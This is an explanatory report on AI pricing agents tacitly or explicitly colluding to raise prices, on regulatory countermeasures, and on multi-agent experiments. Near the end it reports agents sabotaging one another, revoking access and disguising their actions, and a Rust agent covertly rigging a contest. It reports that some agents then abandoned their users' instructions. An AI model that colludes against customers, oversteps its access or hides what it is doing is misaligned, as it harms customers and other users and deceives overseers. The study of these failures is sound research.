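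## AI agents in markets and shared workspaces

Cooperation between sellers can harm their customers, as in the earlier example of two shops. In one of CoopEval's four games, two sellers cooperate fully when both charge the top price of $5.

### Prices between competition and monopoly

Economists study this problem with repeated price competition, or Bertrand competition. In each round, every seller sets a price, and customers then decide what to buy. Most of the experiments below use a market where each unit costs 1 to make and the products are similar but not identical. Seller i sells

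qᵢ = exp(4(2 − pᵢ)) / (1 + the sum of exp(4(2 − pⱼ)) over all sellers j)

units at a price of pᵢ and earns a profit of (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. The 1 in the denominator allows for customers who buy nothing.

The competitive price is the one-round Nash equilibrium price, 1.47 with two sellers. The monopoly price, 1.93, maximises the sellers' joint profit. The table shows the outcomes at these prices. The customers' gain is the value of what they buy minus what they pay.

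| Prices | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| both competitive | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| seller 1 competitive, seller 2 monopoly | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| both monopoly | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The two sellers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, they gain a combined 0.23 and the customers lose 0.39.

By the folk theorem, patient sellers can sustain the monopoly price when the game repeats. If a rival charges the monopoly price of 1.93, a seller's best price for a single round is 1.66, which raises its profit from 0.34 to 0.41. But if any price cut leads to competitive prices forever, charging the monopoly price is an equilibrium once the discount factor γ is about 0.4 or more.

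To compare markets, researchers use a profit index:

Δ = (average profit per seller − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. An average profit of 0.28 gives an index of about 0.5. The index can be negative when prices are very high as well as when they are low. If both sellers charged 3, most customers would buy nothing, and the index would be about −1.6.

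### Do pricing algorithms learn to punish?

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies independent Q-learners that set prices in this market. Each seller chose from 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous round. Sellers tried random prices often at first, then less and less. The discount factor was 0.95.

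The algorithms learned slowly, taking 850,000 rounds on average at typical settings. By the end, the profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on how fast the algorithms learned and how much they experimented. At the settings the researchers examined most closely, the index was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. When two sellers had different costs, the one with higher costs got a disproportionate share of the gain.

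High prices alone don't show that the sellers had learned to cooperate, because the sellers might have failed to discover that cutting prices is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until learning had finished and forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller then cut its price too, for example from a shared price of 1.78 to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

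The researchers also removed the conditions that punishment depends on. Sellers without memory can't punish, and they learned to charge close to the competitive price. With a discount factor of 0.35, which makes punishment too weak a threat, the index fell to 0.16. The gaps between the permitted prices could account for 0.12 of that.

Other researchers dispute how widely this explanation applies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022), who show that too little experimentation can also produce high prices. A seller might try a lower price while its rival is trying an even lower one, record a poor profit, and rarely try that price again. Calvano and colleagues doubt an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which algorithms with no memory and no concern for the future restricted their output more than algorithms that could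 punish.

A better learning algorithm would discover a profitable price cut that its predecessor had missed, but it would have no reason to cut its price if its rival would retaliate. In about half of the sessions that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's, and in the rest it was usually close to a best response. This supports the punishment explanation for these algorithms.

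Many other algorithms don't keep prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. The clearest exception was UCB, which kept prices near the permitted maximum when it played a copy of itself. These high prices look like incomplete learning, because UCB records only its own profit from each price and either copy could have earned much more by changing its price.

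Regret theory helps explain why many algorithms became competitive. In this market, no correlated equilibrium lets a seller earn more than one price step above cost, so learners that eliminate Hart and Mas-Colell's more detailed kind of regret can't keep prices high. Some coarse correlated equilibria have high prices, so learners that eliminate only the simpler kind of regret could still keep prices high.

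Field evidence suggests that pricing software can affect real customers. Lee cites Assad and colleagues' (2024) study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose in local duopolies after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

### Language models that avoid price wars

Companies are unlikely to let an algorithm lose money for hundreds of thousands of rounds while it learns, but language models don't need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received its costs, up to 100 rounds of market history and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions didn't include the demand formula, reveal that its rival was a computer program or suggest cooperating.

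The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. In both, they told the agent to maximise long-run profit. In the first, they added that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability. In the second, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. When asked, agents given the first set also said that undercutting increases sales, so the second set hadn't simply given agents new information.

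To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were about avoiding one. The researchers then returned to earlier points in the games, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and continued the games. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had the first time. This is better evidence than the notes alone because it shows that such a sentence changes the agent's prices. The agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival's cut and raise them after a rival's increase, and these responses faded over several rounds.

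Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting. They found similar behaviour in auctions.

Sellers can cooperate without agreeing on a price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to supply, and total supply determined the prices. The agents divided the market. According to Lee, each of the two firms withdrew from the product the other could make more cheaply.

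### Differences in patience, information and set-up

These experiments mostly paired identical agents, but competing firms may buy different software and give it different data. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how such differences affect prices, mainly using the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They set an agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level, a different measure from the profit index.

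| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| two patient agents | 22% |
| one patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| one with more market data, one with less | 7% |
| one larger model, one smaller (both patient) | 21% |
| language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| language model and a Q-learner with a fixed strategy | 2% |
| three patient agents | 36% |
| four patient agents | 11% |
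| five patient agents | 3% |

Repeated-game theory predicts that sellers will find it harder to keep prices high if they are short-sighted, because future punishment deters them less, or if they have less access to their rivals' past prices, because they can't reliably detect a price cut.

The figure for three sellers is high partly because prices have more room to rise. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 46% above it with three, so prices could rise further with three sellers even if cooperation were no stronger.

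A difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, although they took longer to settle than two models of the same size did.

Bichler and colleagues show that how a firm connects a model to the market can matter as much as which model it chooses. Two copies of an agent that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set one price every round kept prices high, even when their products were identical. Other agents received a summary of their own past profits and only occasionally updated their probabilities of choosing each price, and two of these moved towards competitive prices. In some mixed markets, one agent set a high price and the other regularly undercut it, yet both prices stayed above cost.

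### Who leads and who profits

Lee studied markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four companies (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash) with as little reasoning as each allowed. The instructions were a shorter version of the ones that had led to near-monopoly profits in the study by Fish and colleagues. Each combination of models played 20 games of 200 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

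The table covers the last 50 rounds. The customer index is 1 when customers do as well as under competition and 0 when they do as badly as under monopoly.

| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Customer index | Games with settled prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 | 19 |
| four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 | 19 |
| four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 14 |
| four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 | 0 |
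| two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 | 20 |
| two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 | 14 |
| two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.69 | 16 |
| one of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 | 5 |

The GPT sellers had the lowest profits and the highest prices. Their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, which hurt both sellers and customers. With two GPT sellers in the market, prices rarely settled, whichever model ran the other two sellers.

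Gemini pushed prices up in mixed markets. It always opened at 3.00, higher than the average opening price of any other model. All the sellers then adjusted their prices for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude almost stopped responding. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to only 22% of new undercuts.

This made Gemini easy to undercut. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek's sellers had a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini's. This pattern is familiar from theories of price leadership, in which the firm that sets the high price loses sales to firms that charge slightly less. Across the six pairings of two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. With one seller of each model, Claude did slightly better than DeepSeek.

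Leading can still be worthwhile. Suppose one owner chooses the model for two of the four sellers and another owner chooses for the other two. The following table uses the profit indexes from Lee's experiment.

| | Second owner: Gemini | Second owner: DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| First owner: Gemini | 0.72, 0.72 | 0.59, 0.87 |
| First owner: DeepSeek | 0.87, 0.59 | 0.24, 0.24 |

This is a game of Chicken. Each owner would rather have the follower, but if the other owner has already chosen DeepSeek, choosing Gemini rather than DeepSeek raises an owner's index from 0.24 to 0.59. That choice also hurts customers, whose index falls from 0.76 to 0.32.

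Mixing models had no consistent effect on profits. When two models shared a market, the three pairings that included Gemini were more profitable than the average of the corresponding single-model markets, and the three without it were less profitable. The market with one seller of each model was also less profitable, even though it included Gemini. Most of these differences are uncertain, and the evidence is strongest for the lower profit in the market with one seller of each model. The ranking may also change with the next version of any model. A more general problem for an authority is deciding which firm is responsible, because the firm that raised prices could gain little from it while a firm that only followed gained more.

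### Attempts to bring prices down

A regulator could change what the agents earn, bring in more competition, or order firms to tell their agents not to collude. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested all three on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents with Fish and colleagues' instructions. The table gives results for the instructions that had led to higher prices. Garra's index uses prices instead of profits, but 0 still means competition and 1 means monopoly.

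| Measure | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 |

For the expected damages, a program estimated the chance that an authority would detect the high prices, multiplied it by the seller's accumulated overcharge, and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. The agents received only the reduced profit figure, with no explanation. The third seller chose prices at random around the old competitive level. Adding it also lowered the competitive price to 1.38, so part of its effect is ordinary competition.

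Each figure comes from only seven games with one model. The damages also depended on a program that knew the competitive and monopoly prices, which a real authority would have to estimate. The original instructions mattered more than the warning. When they mentioned undercutting, the index was already −0.17 without any other measure.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written ban on collusion with enforcement in a market where two firms choose quantities of several products. They ran 90 games under each of three conditions, using pairs of the same model and pairs from different companies. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of games without rules, and a ban in the prompt did not reliably improve on this. It fell to 5.6% when a program looked for signs of collusion in the public market results and applied penalties from a published list.

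The evidence on written instructions is mixed. Garra's warning lowered prices, and Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, but the ban in *Institutional AI* had no reliable effect. Measures that changed the agents' payoffs worked better, as contracts did in CoopEval. The players in CoopEval wrote the contracts for their own benefit, but someone outside the market has to design and enforce penalties that protect customers.

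### Copies of one model in the same market

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a pricing game in which three to eight sellers each tried to maximise their own profit. All had a wholesale cost of 10. When the sellers had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which sellers would cover which niches.

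The sellers still colluded when Anthropic removed all direct communication, matching each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic gives no profit index for this game. Competing sellers with the same costs can also charge the same price, so we can't tell from the matching prices alone how much customers lost.

Similar agents may find it easy to match prices because they tend to make the same choices. In Lee's study, Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 cases, and every Claude seller opened at exactly 2.50. In 4 of the 20 games with only Gemini sellers, the price stayed at 3.00, far above the monopoly level, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The sellers called this a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

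Anthropic's study has several examples outside markets. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branches of the shared code the same name. Agents in a writing workshop, given no guidance on subject matter, repeatedly chose the same title for their first story.

In an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. Anthropic reports this in one sentence, without payoffs or cooperation rates, so it is only an example. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, players who always make the same choice can only reach (3,3) or (1,1), so a player who was sure the other would match its choice would expect more from cooperating. These agents were very similar and could talk, but they still defected together, which shows that similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation.

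Similarity causes another problem when agents need to act differently. In Chicken, two copies that make the same choice either both swerve or both crash. One can swerve while the other goes straight only if something distinguishes them, such as different roles or separate random numbers.

Agents that make the same choices can also overload a shared system. Suppose 100 agents share a system that can handle 60 requests at a time, and each sends a request with probability one half. If they decide independently, they will overload the system less than 2% of the time. If they all make the same choice, they will overload it half the time, even though each agent sends just as many requests on average.

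Anthropic saw a severe version of this when it asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested access about 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted only 117. Each agent had a reason to send more requests as long as the others did, though all would have done better with fewer requests.

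Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they will have different information and won't all be Claude models. It still expects many agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would. A forum where agents can agree on common rules might help with overloading, but the private channel in the pricing game also let sellers agree, and they used it against their customers.

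### Working together on the same project

Agents with the same goal can also fail to work together. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. However, the group processed about four times as much text and could search more widely. In the code that both approaches searched, they found about as many flaws for the same amount of text. The agents in the group did specialise and develop their own tools. Only 12 flaws were found by both approaches.

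Coordination was harder when agents depended on each other's work. Groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building an online fantasy game, and all the games were poor. Agents using the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes and abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared work and also had a high rate of accepted changes.

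Another experiment tested how well agents share information. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while each fact favouring the right one was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for other models. The agents had the same goal, and a single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the failures came from how the groups shared and weighed information.

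In a further test, an agent had to choose routes and make similar decisions using reports from four other agents, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could compare the reports. When the liar lied most often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Groups therefore need to be able to doubt an unreliable source and also believe a lone member who knows something the others don't, and these abilities can conflict.

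### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic based its last experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. In each four-hour episode, three copies of the same model had to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed.

The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Every model Anthropic tested resorted to some form of sabotage. Agents disrupted one another's work, took away one another's access and disguised what they were doing.

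Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and sorted the outcomes into four groups: all three agents agreed on a resolution (a truce), one agent locked the others out by force, all but one agent gave up, or the conflict did not end.

| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | most by force or not at all |
| Opus 4.8 | most settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | most settled within two hours, some by force at first and later by a truce |
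| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, some after one agent had first used force |

In many of the successful episodes, the agents realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. But Anthropic doesn't conclude that more capable models are simply better at resolving conflicts. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict, and a more capable agent can lock others out faster. The 98% figure measures only how episodes ended, so it doesn't account for damage done before then.

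Each agent in this experiment had an instruction but no payoff table, so it had to work out how much its user cared about the choice of language, a working program, and harm to other people's work. An agent that assumes its user also wants a working program has a reason to stop fighting before it wins, while one that considers only its instruction does not. Both may have received the same instruction, so researchers can't calculate an equilibrium from the wording alone.

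Only one language could replace Python in the program, so at most one of the three users could get what they had asked for. If the agents stood down, no user got their choice, at least until a person made a decision. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest for the best-performing version and the losers accepted the result, so one user got the language they wanted.

The contest was also a form of bargaining. In one episode, the agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but that Rust would probably win, and it warned itself not to be seen favoring its own side. The other two agents agreed to the contest, lost, and gave up on their users' instructions. If all three agents worked for the same company, it may have wanted this result, since it would get a single working program chosen by a test. But if they worked for different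 users, two of those users had their instructions dropped because of a contest they hadn't agreed to.
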